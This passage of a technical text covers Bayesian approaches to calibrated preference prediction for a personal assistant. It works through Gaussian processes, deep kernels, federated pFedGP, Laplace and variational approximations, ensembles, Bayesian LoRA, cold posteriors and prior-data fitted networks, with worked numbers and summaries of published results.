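In this example, x is a meeting's length in hours minus one, so x = 0 is a one-hour meeting and x = 3 is a four-hour meeting. The user has rated only one meeting, which lasted an hour, and rated it one point above the average user's rating. With ℓ = 1, s² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the matrix K + σ²I is the number 1.1. The posterior mean is k(x, 0)/1.1 and the variance is 1 − k(x, 0)²/1.1.

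| Distance x from the rated meeting | Kernel value k(x, 0) | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | almost 1 |

Three hours away, the rating has almost no effect, and the model is nearly as uncertain as it was before the user rated anything.

Rating more one-hour meetings barely reduces the uncertainty about longer ones. After 500 such ratings, the variance at x = 0 is 0.0002, but at x = 1 it has fallen only from 0.67 to 0.63. The variance formula also doesn't contain y, so for a fixed kernel, a surprising rating results in the same variance as an expected one.

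### Yes-or-no answers and comparisons

If the answers are acceptances and refusals, f becomes the logit and the posterior is no longer Gaussian, as with the Bayesian heads. The *Laplace approximation* replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. Pólya-Gamma augmentation instead adds one auxiliary random variable per answer. Given those variables, the posterior is exactly Gaussian, so we can sample the variables and f in turn.

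Suppose a user has accepted five one-hour meetings, and the logit has a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and the same length scale as before. The predictive probability of acceptance is about 0.75 for another one-hour meeting, 0.66 for a two-hour meeting and 0.50 for an eight-hour workshop. The small ReLU network from earlier gave such a workshop a probability of 0.9997. The 0.50 comes entirely from the prior mean, so developers who know how often people in general accept all-day events should build that rate into the mean function.

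People often find it easier to compare two options than to rate one. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, give every item a hidden utility f, put a Gaussian process prior on f, and assume that a user prefers item v to item u with probability

Φ((f(v) − f(u)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and σ² is the noise variance on each utility. Finding the peak of the posterior is a convex problem, so a numerical search can't get stuck at a lower peak, and the Laplace approximation gives the rest. For a new pair, the predicted probability is Φ of the difference in posterior means divided by √(2σ² + w), where w is the posterior variance of the difference. If the means differ by 1 and σ² is 0.1, the forecast is 0.99 when the model knows the difference exactly and 0.82 when w is 1. Because w includes the covariance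 between the two utilities, the model can be sure which of two similar items the user prefers without being sure how much the user likes either.

*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of model to learn how 13 people liked a game controller to vibrate. Each person made 40 comparisons between vibrations with four adjustable properties, such as intensity and rhythm, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The model treats less confident answers as noisier. Under the model, if the utilities of two vibrations differ by 1, a "very sure" answer favours the better one almost always, but a "very unsure" answer does so only 54% of the time and so carries little information. Zhang and colleagues report high predictive accuracy and a low workload, though for a small group. They assume that tastes vary smoothly and stay fixed during the session,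 and they leave out context, such as what the person is doing.

*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) adds the operating context as an input to the utility function and also fits a separate model to each user. Both studies therefore need no data from other people, but they do need either many questions per person or a small number of settings to learn about.

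### Everything depends on the kernel

The kernel determines how much one rating affects predictions for events of other lengths. With a length scale of 10 hours instead of 1, the single rating of a one-hour meeting would lower the variance for the eight-hour workshop from 1 to 0.44 and move its mean by 0.71. That rating has the same probability under both length scales, so it can't be used to choose between them. The length scale has to come from more ratings, other users or the engineer's judgement.

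Distance becomes uninformative when inputs have many features. Suppose an assistant describes invitations by 100 independent features, each with variance 1. The squared distance between two random invitations is then about 200, give or take 28. With a length scale of 1, every pair has a kernel value of practically zero, so the user's answers have practically no effect on predictions for new invitations. With a length scale of 10, about two thirds of all pairs have values between 0.32 and 0.42, so every answer counts about equally for every invitation. Distance is even less informative for images, because moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values but not its content. Text has the same problem, because two invitations can share most of their words and ask for different things.

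*Deep kernel learning* applies a standard kernel to the output of a neural network g instead of the raw inputs, so that the kernel becomes k(g(x), g(x′)). If g maps invitations with similar meanings to nearby points, distance is informative again. The Bayesian last layer from the previous chapter is a special case with a linear kernel. Researchers usually train g by maximizing the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the data after averaging over f:

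log p(y) = −½ log|K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y + constant.

The first term penalises complex kernels, and the second rewards a good fit. Early researchers on deep kernels expected the penalty to prevent overfitting on its own.

### Deep kernels can overfit worse than ordinary networks

Ober and colleagues tested that expectation on a curve with one input and 200 noisy points. The deep kernel produced a jagged fit that was badly wrong outside the data. An ordinary network with the same layers also overfitted, but less. Training was unstable, and different random starts gave very different curves.

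Their explanation begins with a proof that, if training can also adjust the kernel's overall scale, the fit term has the same value at the optimum for every kernel. Kernels then differ only in the complexity penalty, which is lowest when all the points are highly correlated. For example, for two points with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the penalty ½ log|K + σ²I| is 0.10 if they are uncorrelated and −0.78 if their correlation is 1. A flexible network can lower the penalty by moving all the data close together in feature space, whether or not the points belong together.

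A Gaussian process is meant to be uncertain away from the data, but a learned kernel can make it confident there. If the kernel gave x = 0 and x = 3 a correlation of 0.99, the posterior variance at x = 3 in the table would be 0.11 instead of almost 1.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who invented deep kernels, dispute this explanation in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025). They point out that the best overall scale depends on the rest of the kernel and on the data, so how well a kernel fits the data still affects which one is selected. They add that the same argument would predict enormous length scales for ordinary kernels, which doesn't happen in practice. I find the algebra convincing but the comparison with ordinary kernels less so, because an ordinary kernel has one length scale to adjust and a network has thousands of weights. Wilson and colleagues also concede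 that the marginal likelihood can be a poor guide to performance on new data. They recommend other ways of training, including keeping a pretrained network fixed and fitting only the Gaussian process on top.

Deep kernels did have advantages on larger datasets. When Ober and colleagues estimated ages from 23,708 photographs, a pretrained deep kernel had an average log likelihood of −4.7 on unseen photographs, against −48.7 for the ordinary network. But this advantage depended on training with small random batches, which add noise that limits overfitting. Increasing the batch size from 100 to 200 raised the training objective but lowered the log likelihood on unseen photographs to −10.4. One user's data usually fit in a single batch, so training would lack this noise. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) likewise warns that a deep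 kernel fitted to one small dataset can overfit while appearing simple.

### pFedGP

The remedy is to learn the kernel from many users and keep only the Gaussian process personal. Achituve, Shamsian and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Gaussian Processes*, developed this idea for *federated learning*, in which a server trains a model across many devices, called clients, without collecting their raw data. Their method, pFedGP, repeats these steps:

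1. The server sends the current network to five randomly chosen clients.
2. Each client computes features for its own examples and fits a Gaussian process classifier to some of them.
3. The client adjusts its copy of the network so that the classifier better predicts its remaining examples.
4. The server averages the adjusted networks.

A new client keeps the trained network's weights fixed and only conditions a Gaussian process on its own data, so it can't overfit the kernel even with five examples.

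For clients with very little data, a variant adds *inducing points*, artificial examples in feature space that the clients learn together. Each client combines these with its own examples when making predictions, which can distort its base rates. If a client has 90 examples of one class and 10 of another, adding 50 inducing points to each class changes the ratio to 70:30, so the method reweights its predictions to restore the original ratio.

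Achituve and colleagues divided standard image collections among simulated clients. On CIFAR-100, each client had ten of the 100 categories. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | 800 images per client | 400 images per client | 80 images per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network and Gaussian process for each client | 52.1 | 45.6 | 30.9 |
| One shared model without personalisation | 23.6 | 24.0 | 20.4 |
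| Best earlier personalised method | 60.0 | 52.3 | 34.1 |
| pFedGP | 63.3 | 61.3 | 50.6 |
| pFedGP with shared inducing points | 60.2 | 58.5 | 55.7 |

The advantage is largest with 80 images, or about eight per category, and the inducing points help only at that size. The number of clients also rose from 50 to 500 across the table, but in another test the researchers kept it at 50 and varied only the data. With 20 images per client, from two categories of the simpler CIFAR-10, the variant with inducing points was still 77.7% accurate.

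Achituve and colleagues compared the methods' calibration on CIFAR-100 with 800 and 400 images per client. With 800 images, the pFedGP models had the best expected calibration error and Brier score in almost all cases. Temperature scaling improved the competing methods but needed a separate validation set, and pFedGP gained little from it. These results do not cover the clients with 80 images, where calibration is most in doubt. pFedGP's calibration also depended partly on computational choices. Achituve and colleagues averaged log probabilities instead of probabilities because that gave better calibration, and they ran the sampler for longer when measuring calibration.

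These benchmarks also make personalisation easier than it would be for an assistant, because clients see different categories but never disagree about what a picture shows. When the researchers removed each client's own examples from the inducing-point variant at prediction time, accuracy often stayed about the same (68.2% against 68.3% in one setting), although the model still had information about which categories the client had. Two users of an assistant can give opposite answers to the same invitation. Inducing points with shared labels would then record what people in general prefer, and only the user's own answers could move the forecast away from that.

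### Successors to pFedGP

The 2021 experiments used small networks trained from scratch, which makes their accuracies mainly of historical interest. Xie and Yan (2026), in *Personalized Federated Hierarchical Gaussian Processes for Privacy-Preserving Modeling of Heterogeneous Distributed Systems*, keep a Gaussian process for each client but add an explicit population. Each observation of client i is

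y = f_g(x) + f_δ,i(x) + f_i(x) + noise,

where f_g is common to all clients, f_δ,i is the client's systematic deviation from it and f_i is a local remainder. All three have Gaussian process priors, and the deviation uses the common kernel multiplied by a number φ. For the assistant, f_g would be how people in general respond to each kind of invitation. Far from the user's own answers, the forecast would return to f_g instead of to zero, with a variance that still includes how much users differ. This is shrinkage again, applied to functions instead of acceptance rates.

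Xie and Yan report that their method classified faults in an industrial press perfectly with 13.77% of its cycles labelled. Their clients are machines and air-quality stations, so it is unclear how well the method would describe people's preferences.

*Cost-Free Personalization via Information-Geometric Projection in Bayesian Federated Learning* (2025) uses distributions over network weights instead of Gaussian processes. It reports better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on data from all clients together, but claims only highly competitive performance on each client's own data, which matter more for personalisation.

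### Computational costs

Exact inference in a Gaussian process takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n², because it has to factorise the n × n matrix K + σ²I. This is rarely a problem for one user, since five answers take almost no time and 500 take a small fraction of a second. With comparisons, n is the number of distinct items, so 40 comparisons give an n of at most 80. But if a service put five answers from each of a million users into one exact Gaussian process, the matrix alone would need about 200 terabytes of memory.

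Inducing points can also reduce this computation. When M of them represent the data, the time is proportional to M²n + M³. In one of Achituve and colleagues' tests, using 80 inducing points instead of the full model cut the time to predict about 1,800 images for a client from 1.08 seconds to 0.15 seconds and lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 70.2%. Training pFedGP took one to two hours, compared with about 25 minutes for the other methods, but a service does most of this training before a new user arrives.

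### Cognitive models as priors

A kernel contains only general knowledge about which inputs are similar, but psychology can offer a more specific prior. *Differentiable User Models* (Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski, 2022) argues that learning a neural model of users directly from data is generally infeasible because typical applications are "data starved". It starts instead from cognitive models, programs that simulate how people behave given the limits of their perception and memory. One simulates a person's eye movements as they search a dropdown menu.

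Fitting such a simulator to an individual is slow. Earlier researchers needed 700 hours of processor time to fit the menu model to a single user. Hämäläinen and colleagues did this work before the interaction. They simulated about 1,000 users with different characteristics and trained a *neural process*, a network with some properties of a Gaussian process, to predict each user's next action from earlier ones. The trained network adapts to a new user in milliseconds, without changing its weights.

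On the menu task, the network predicted 93.7% of actions before observing the user and 95.3% after one complete search. The simulator with the user's true parameters reached 97.0%, and a prediction based on the population average reached 92.1%. The gains were small because most simulated users settled on similar strategies. In another experiment, an assistant used the network to guess what the user was looking for and suggest submenus. This cut the average search time from 4.77 to 2.59 seconds, compared with 2.58 seconds for an assistant that knew the target.

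These users were simulated, and the study measured accuracy and time saved, not calibration. Hämäläinen and colleagues also tried a faulty simulator that sent about 35% of eye movements to random wrong places. A network trained only on its output predicted 85.4% of actions after one search and 86.5% after nine, so observing the user for longer hardly corrected the error. Adding the faulty simulations to data from the true population improved predictions when that data covered fewer than about 200 users and worsened them when it covered more.

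## Can a neural network's own weights be treated as uncertain?

A Gaussian process on top of a fixed network treats only the last step of the prediction as unknown. A *Bayesian neural network* instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights themselves, in one layer or in all of them. Bayes' rule applies as before, with θ now standing for the whole list of weights. The predictive probability that the user accepts invitation x is

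P(Y = 1 | x, D) = ∫ σ(f_θ(x)) P(θ | D) dθ,

where f_θ(x) is the network's logit and σ is the logistic function. Each setting of the weights gives a forecast, and the integral averages these forecasts by posterior plausibility. With three kinds of user, the same average had three terms.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a real network. The logit depends on the weights through many nonlinear steps, so no formula gives the answer. Summing over a grid of weight values is also infeasible, because ten values for each of just 100 weights make 10¹⁰⁰ settings. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) notes that even a classifier with a single layer of weights generally has no exact solution. Practical methods therefore replace the posterior with a simpler distribution or a sample of weight settings.

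### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation, which the Bayesian heads used for yes-or-no answers, also works for a whole network:

1. Train the network as usual, with a penalty on large weights that acts as a Gaussian prior.
2. At the trained weights, compute the matrix of second derivatives of the log posterior, called the Hessian. It measures how quickly plausibility falls in each direction.
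3. Invert the negative of this matrix to get a covariance matrix Σ for the weights. Directions in which plausibility falls slowly get a large variance.
4. For a new input, compute the trained network's logit m and the gradient d of that logit with respect to the weights. The logit's variance is then approximately v = dᵀΣd.
5. Replace m with MacKay's corrected logit, m/√(1 + πv/8), and apply the logistic function.

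Suppose the trained network gives an invitation a logit of 4, which is a probability of 0.98. If v is 1, the corrected probability is 0.97. If v is 10, the logit falls to 1.8 and the probability to 0.86, and if v is 100, the probability is 0.65. The correction never changes the sign of a logit, so accuracy stays the same. The divisor varies with the network's uncertainty on each input, whereas temperature scaling uses a single temperature for all inputs.

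The Laplace approximation needs no retraining, but the Hessian of a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries. Software therefore ignores most correlations between weights or applies the method only to the last layer. The approximation also covers only one peak of the posterior and assumes that probability density falls symmetrically around it.

Engineers often add the correction after training, with a prior variance chosen separately. When the record is short, the result can depend heavily on that choice. In the one-weight model from earlier, five acceptances and about 150 training steps gave a weight of 5 and a probability of 0.993. The loss is nearly flat there, so the five answers add only 0.03 to the curvature and the prior determines almost all of the variance. The corrected probability is 0.99 with a prior variance of 1, 0.93 with a variance of 10, and 0.83 with a variance of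 100.

### How a last-layer posterior limits confidence far from the data

ReLU networks become almost certain far from their training data because the logit keeps growing with distance. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to stop this in a yes-or-no classifier. Multiply an input by a number δ and let δ grow. The features eventually grow in proportion to δ, and so does the mean logit m, but the variance v grows as δ². For large v, the correction divides m by roughly √(πv/8), which also grows in proportion to δ. The corrected logit therefore levels off, and the limiting confidence is at most

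σ(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)),

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λ is the variance in the direction where the Gaussian is narrowest.

The two-unit network from earlier gave an eight-hour workshop a probability of 0.9997. If its three last-layer weights (including the constant) are independent, each with a variance of 1, that probability falls to 0.78. For a one-hour meeting, it falls only from 0.78 to 0.74. As meetings grow beyond eight hours, the probability approaches 0.76, well below the theorem's general bound of 0.93 for these weights. A Gaussian process with a suitable mean function would instead return to the population's acceptance rate for long events.

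To test the theory, Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks on pairs of easily confused image categories and then showed them random noise, scaled up by a factor of 100. For a pair from CIFAR-10, average confidence on the noise was 98.9% for the ordinary network and 97.6% after temperature scaling, but 50.6% with the last-layer Laplace approximation. Some of this drop was by design, because the researchers chose the prior variance partly to make the network unsure about noise images. The approximation also lowered average confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%, and the researchers did not check in this experiment whether the lower figure was closer to the network's accuracy.

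The proof covers only two classes. On MNIST, which has ten classes of handwritten digits, the last-layer method left confidence on heavily scaled noise at 99.9%, while a version covering all layers lowered it to 55.6%. The last-layer version is much faster, however, taking 1.7 seconds to make predictions on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and at least 100 for the all-layer versions.

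In the theorem, more distant inputs also have larger feature values. An eight-hour meeting is distant in this sense, but an invitation on an unfamiliar subject may have feature values no larger than those of an invitation on a familiar one.

### Variational inference

*Variational inference* chooses a simple family of distributions in advance and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The most common choice, the *mean-field* approximation, gives each weight its own independent Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s. Training maximizes the evidence lower bound,

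E_q[log P(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

Here q is the approximate posterior. The first term is the average log likelihood under q, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises differences between q and the prior. At each training step, the software draws ε from a standard Gaussian for each weight, sets the weight to μ + sε, and adjusts μ and s along the gradient. To make a prediction, it draws several sets of weights and averages the resulting probabilities.

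This doubles the number of parameters, makes training noisier, and requires a pass through the network for every sample. The independence assumption can also hide the uncertainty that asking the user a question would resolve. For the user who accepted morning meetings with her manager and refused afternoon meetings with clients, sender and hour always agreed, so her record constrains only the sum of their two weights. Suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the record determines the sum with an error variance of 0.1.

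For an afternoon meeting with the manager, the logit is the difference between the two weights. The record contains no information about this difference, so its exact posterior variance is still 2, but the best mean-field approximation gives it a variance of 0.18. If both weights have the same mean, the forecast is 0.5 either way, but the approximation makes the answer seem irreducibly random, even though asking the user a single question would reveal a lot.

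### Dropout, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and ensembles

*Dropout* switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. *Monte Carlo dropout* leaves it on when making predictions, runs the network perhaps ten times, and averages the results. This needs no training beyond ordinary dropout. But the engineer sets the dropout rate, so the spread of the predictions need not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose a single weight of 4 gives a forecast of 0.98, which falls to 0.5 when the weight is dropped. If that happens 10% of the time, the average forecast is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.93, whether the weight was learned from five answers or five thousand (ignoring the rescaling that software usually applies). The *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* calls the procedure "theoretically silly" but grants that it works well enough in experiments for people to keep using it.

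*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* samples from the posterior without assuming its shape. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, uses the gradient to follow its path in small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for numerical error. In the long run, the accepted positions follow the posterior. Every step needs a gradient over the full dataset, which takes little computation for five answers but a lot for a large network. The service must also store many copies of the weights, and a run can stay near one peak of the posterior and miss others.

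A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. In the example with the manager's afternoon meeting, three equally reasonable networks gave 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, which average to 0.5. Training compute and storage grow in proportion to the number of networks, and Lightning UQ Box's *Theory Guide*, the manual for a software library of uncertainty methods, suggests using 5 to 20. The spread of the networks' predictions is a practical measure of uncertainty, but it isn't guaranteed to match a posterior.

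The guide's formula for classification averages the networks' logits before applying the softmax, while Bayes' rule averages their probabilities, which can give a different result. If one network gives a probability of 0.99 and another gives 0.5, averaging the probabilities gives 0.75, but averaging the logits gives 0.91.

### Results on small datasets

Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty*, compared variational Bayesian networks with networks recalibrated after training on 20 tabular datasets, the smallest of which had 194 examples. All the networks had two hidden layers of four units. The recalibration methods were Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve than Platt scaling. Across these datasets and a simulated one, the Bayesian network had the best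 average rank on log loss, 2.1 out of 5. Beta calibration came second with 2.7 and isotonic regression last with 4.3, but only the Bayesian network's advantage over isotonic regression was clear.

The ranking somewhat overstates the Bayesian network's advantage. On three datasets, the ordinary network had the same log loss as always forecasting the base rate, so it had learned nothing that recalibration could correct. Excluding those three, the Bayesian network beat beta calibration on nine real datasets and lost on eight. It did better on the six datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples, where it had a lower log loss than the uncorrected network every time and beat beta calibration on five. The smallest test set had only about 39 cases, so individual results are noisy.

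Ziatdinov (2024), in *Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Neural Networks for Discontinuous and Nonstationary Data*, started from much less data, using a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to train small networks on four points from a curve or ten from a surface. At each step, the algorithm measured a new point where the model was most uncertain. The test functions had sudden jumps or changes in behaviour, which suit a network better than a Gaussian process with a single length scale. By the end, the networks had a lower squared error than the Gaussian process on five of the six curves, whatever their architecture. On the sixth, a two-layer network did worse. However, the networks were not consistently better in the early steps, which matter most for a user with five recorded answers, and they took at least several times as much computation.

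*Bayesian Neural Networks Versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) compares how well an ensemble of five small networks, a mean-field network and a *radial* network predict the energies of titanium dioxide structures. The radial network uses a variational method that does not treat the weights as independent. Each cell below gives the result with 6,330 training structures, then with 1,265. Errors and standard deviations are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

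| Method | Average error | Average stated standard deviation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 6 → 35 | 11 → 46 | 0.10 → 0.20 |
| Mean-field network | 21 → 54 | 41 → 115 | 0.13 → 0.27 |
| Radial network | 21 → 77 | 21 → 45 | 0.06 → 0.05 |

The calibration error compares how often the predicted intervals contain the true value with how often they should. By this measure the radial network was the best calibrated, although Farris and colleagues conclude that the ensemble was. Yet on the smaller training set the radial network's log loss was 58, compared with −3.3 for the ensemble (log loss can be negative for continuous quantities). Some of its predictions had very large errors despite small predicted uncertainties. The calibration error doesn't reflect the size of these errors because it measures only how often intervals miss, not by how much.

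The ensemble again had the lowest log loss on a second collection, of 7,165 small organic molecules, though both variational networks had a slightly lower root-mean-square error. The ensemble also predicted about 20 times faster in the titanium dioxide tests, because the variational networks needed 20 samples each.

### Bayesian fine-tuning of language models

A distribution over all the weights of a language model would be too large to handle. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) trains fewer numbers by keeping each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adding a product BA of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million. Bayesian versions keep a distribution over some or all of these numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) estimates this distribution with the Laplace approximation after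 ordinary fine-tuning. Later methods learn it during fine-tuning.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared such methods on open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their results for ordinary fine-tuning, which gives a point estimate, show how much there is to repair:

| Task | Accuracy, before → after | Log loss, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small training set (common sense, two options) | 0.511 → 0.760 | 1.66 → 2.61 |
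| SLAKE (questions about medical images) | 0.789 → 0.892 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 0.502 → 0.513 | 1.75 → 4.76 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA (matching formulas to curves) | 0.673 → 0.966 | 1.92 → 0.09 |

On the first three tasks, fine-tuning improved accuracy but worsened log loss. Always forecasting 0.5 on Winogrande would give a log loss of 0.69, far better than the fine-tuned model's 2.61. Pretraining evidently does not prevent overconfidence after fine-tuning on small datasets, although even these are much larger than one user's record.

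When Samplawski and colleagues varied the size of the Winogrande training set, the Bayesian methods beat the point estimates on small sets, but the results of all methods converged as the sets grew. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of science knowledge, temperature scaling did about as well as two leading Bayesian methods at every model size. It was also competitive when the researchers added noise to medical images. The researchers recommend temperature scaling to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier and can collect a validation set.

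The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage when the model could choose its own training examples. On SymbolicRegressionQA, each model started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly requested ten more. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace achieved a lower log loss than the point estimates. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace's estimate of the Hessian was poor because there were so few examples. The Bayesian methods chose examples by the disagreement between sampled models, while the others used the entropy (overall uncertainty) of a single forecast, so the Bayesian methods' advantage may come from choosing better examples as well as from making better forecasts.

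Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian-LoRA* that their method reduces expected calibration error by up to 84% compared with ordinary LoRA and takes about 1.2 times as much computation to train. In that best case, an error of 0.30 would fall to about 0.05. Given Samplawski and colleagues' results, a comparison with a temperature-scaled model would be more informative.

### What does a prior on weights assume about people?

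Ziatdinov concedes that meaningful priors for network weights are hard to define, because no single weight is clearly connected to anything observable. Researchers usually give every weight a Gaussian prior centred on zero, for convenience.

Such a prior can contain strong assumptions about users even when it looks cautious. In the one-weight model, the weight is a logit, so a prior standard deviation of 10 implies that about three quarters of users accept either fewer than 5% or more than 95% of invitations from colleagues. After five acceptances, the exact Bayesian forecast for a sixth is about 0.98 under this prior, compared with 0.75 when the standard deviation is 1. Averaging over the posterior therefore doesn't prevent overconfidence if the prior favours extreme behaviour.

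One reply is that the results may not be very sensitive to these choices. Ziatdinov's networks stayed competitive across three architectures and three priors on the measurement noise, but he did not vary the prior on the weights. A stronger reply is to learn the prior from other users, as hierarchical models do. With LoRA, the prior is easier to interpret, because an adapter of zero leaves the pretrained model unchanged. A prior centred on zero is therefore centred on the pretrained model's behaviour, which is sensible if its forecasts fit people in general.

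### Cold posteriors

A more serious objection is that the true posterior may predict worse than a distorted one. A *cold posterior* is the posterior density raised to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1, and rescaled to integrate to one. At T = 0.1, this is equivalent to counting both the data and the prior ten times. For the user with five acceptances, the posterior changes from Beta(11, 4) to Beta(101, 31). The forecast rises only from 0.73 to 0.77, but the standard deviation of the acceptance rate falls from 0.11 to 0.04, even though the user has not answered any more invitations.

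Wenzel and colleagues sampled carefully from the posteriors of popular image and text networks in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). Predictions from the true posterior were systematically worse than those from ordinary point estimates, while cold posteriors improved predictions significantly. They questioned whether approximating the posterior more accurately is useful if it predicts badly.

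Defenders of Bayesian networks blamed the model of the data. Laurence Aitchison argued that because the makers of image collections often keep only pictures on which several people agreed, a practice called curation, each label is more reliable than the likelihood assumes and deserves extra weight. *Data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of each image, also makes it unclear how many independent examples there are. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation, augmentation or the prior alone. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect and that its exact conditions have been hard to identify.

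The later paper *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the cold posterior effect occurs only when the posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data too loosely. A wrong prior or likelihood therefore produces the effect only if it leads to underfitting. The paper also defends adjusting the temperature as a legitimate remedy. This explanation makes the effect a symptom of a poor model and not a refutation of Bayes' rule, but it does not supply a better prior. The variational methods in Samplawski and colleagues' 2026 benchmark still use a temperature-like setting, a factor β that multiplies the divergence from the prior. Values below 1 weaken the prior's influence on the posterior.

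Cooling is risky for personalisation because one user's five answers are too few to choose a temperature by testing, just as they were too few to choose a penalty on the weights. The argument from curation also does not justify counting a user's answers more than once, because invitations do not come with labels that several people have checked.

### Reducible uncertainty can be too low when data are few

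Andrew Foong and colleagues proved in 2020 that approximate inference can underestimate uncertainty in the gaps between groups of data. In networks with one hidden layer, the mean-field approximation and Monte Carlo dropout sometimes cannot represent much greater uncertainty in a gap than at the data on either side, even when the exact posterior does. An assistant that has seen only half-hour and all-day meetings could therefore be too confident about a three-hour one.

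The same researchers proved that deeper mean-field networks can represent such uncertainty, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues argued in the same year that depth can make up for the missing correlations. But training may not find a suitable distribution even if one exists, and in Foong's experiments with deeper networks it often did not. The forum survey describes a similar pattern in a toy problem with six data points, where dropout and variational inference were less confident than an ensemble near the data but more confident away from it.

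Recent comparisons don't settle how much this weakness matters in practice. Farris and colleagues found that ensembles did better in most of their tests, but Samplawski and colleagues found that samples from the better approximations for language models often beat ensembles with less training. Neither study tested predictions in a gap deliberately left between groups of examples.

The total reducible uncertainty can also be wrong. It should grow as the training set shrinks, but Mohammed Fellaji and Frédéric Pennerath reported in 2024 that it sometimes collapsed in Bayesian networks trained on little data. In Farris and colleagues' experiment, the radial network's uncertainty grew, but too little. When the network was trained on the smaller set, its average error nearly quadrupled, while its stated standard deviation only doubled.

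A deep ensemble can fail in the same way when a user's answers are unanimous. If three copies of the one-weight model start with weights of −1, 0 and 1, and each trains on five acceptances for 150 steps, all three reach a weight of about 5 and a probability of 0.993. Training has erased the differences between their starting points, and adding more copies would not help.

One remedy mentioned in the forum survey is to pull each network towards a different point instead of pulling them all towards zero. With a prior variance of 1 and the same three values as centres, the trained copies give probabilities of 0.66, 0.76 and 0.85. Their average, 0.76, is close to the exact Bayesian forecast of 0.75, and the differences between them now reflect how little can be learned from five answers. With more answers, the data would outweigh the different centres and the copies would converge. An engineer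 still has to choose the distribution from which to draw the centres, and with five answers per user that choice largely determines the forecast.

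## Can a pretrained network learn to update on a few observations?

A Bayesian neural network needs a prior over its weights, which don't correspond to anything observable, and an approximation to the posterior, which can't be computed exactly. Both difficulties come from applying Bayes' rule to the weights. But Bayes' rule is itself a function that takes observations and returns a forecast, and neural networks are good at learning functions from examples. On this view, we don't have to choose between neural networks and Bayesian models, because a network trained on many small prediction problems can directly output the Bayesian forecast for a new one.

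### Training on simulated users

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, call such a model a *prior-data fitted network*. Its training repeats four steps, given here for the assistant that answers invitations:

1. Draw a task from the prior. Here a task is a simulated user, whose acceptance rate comes from the Beta(6, 4) population.
2. Draw data from the task, for instance six answers by this user.
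3. Hide one answer and give the network the other five as input.
4. Score the network's forecast of the hidden answer by log loss, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

Every training round uses a new simulated user, and the real user's record is not used in training. The network takes that record as input and produces a forecast in one pass, without changing its weights, so five unanimous answers cannot make the weights grow.

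Suppose the loop has simulated 100,000 users. About 12,600 of them accepted their first five invitations, and about 3,400 of those refused the sixth. The training data therefore contain the refusals that one user's record lacked, so a network that forecast 100% after five acceptances would have an infinite loss. The forecast with the lowest average loss for this group is the fraction who accepted the sixth invitation, 0.73, which is also the Bayesian forecast.

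Müller and colleagues prove that this works for any prior. Write D for the visible record, x for the new input, y for the hidden answer, q for the network's forecast and p for the posterior predictive distribution. Among all simulated tasks with the same D and x, the hidden answers follow p(y | x, D), so the average loss on them is

−Σ p(y | x, D) log q(y | x, D) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q), summed over the possible answers y.

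The entropy H(p) does not depend on the network, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when q equals p. A network flexible enough to represent the posterior predictive distribution therefore minimizes the loss by outputting that distribution.

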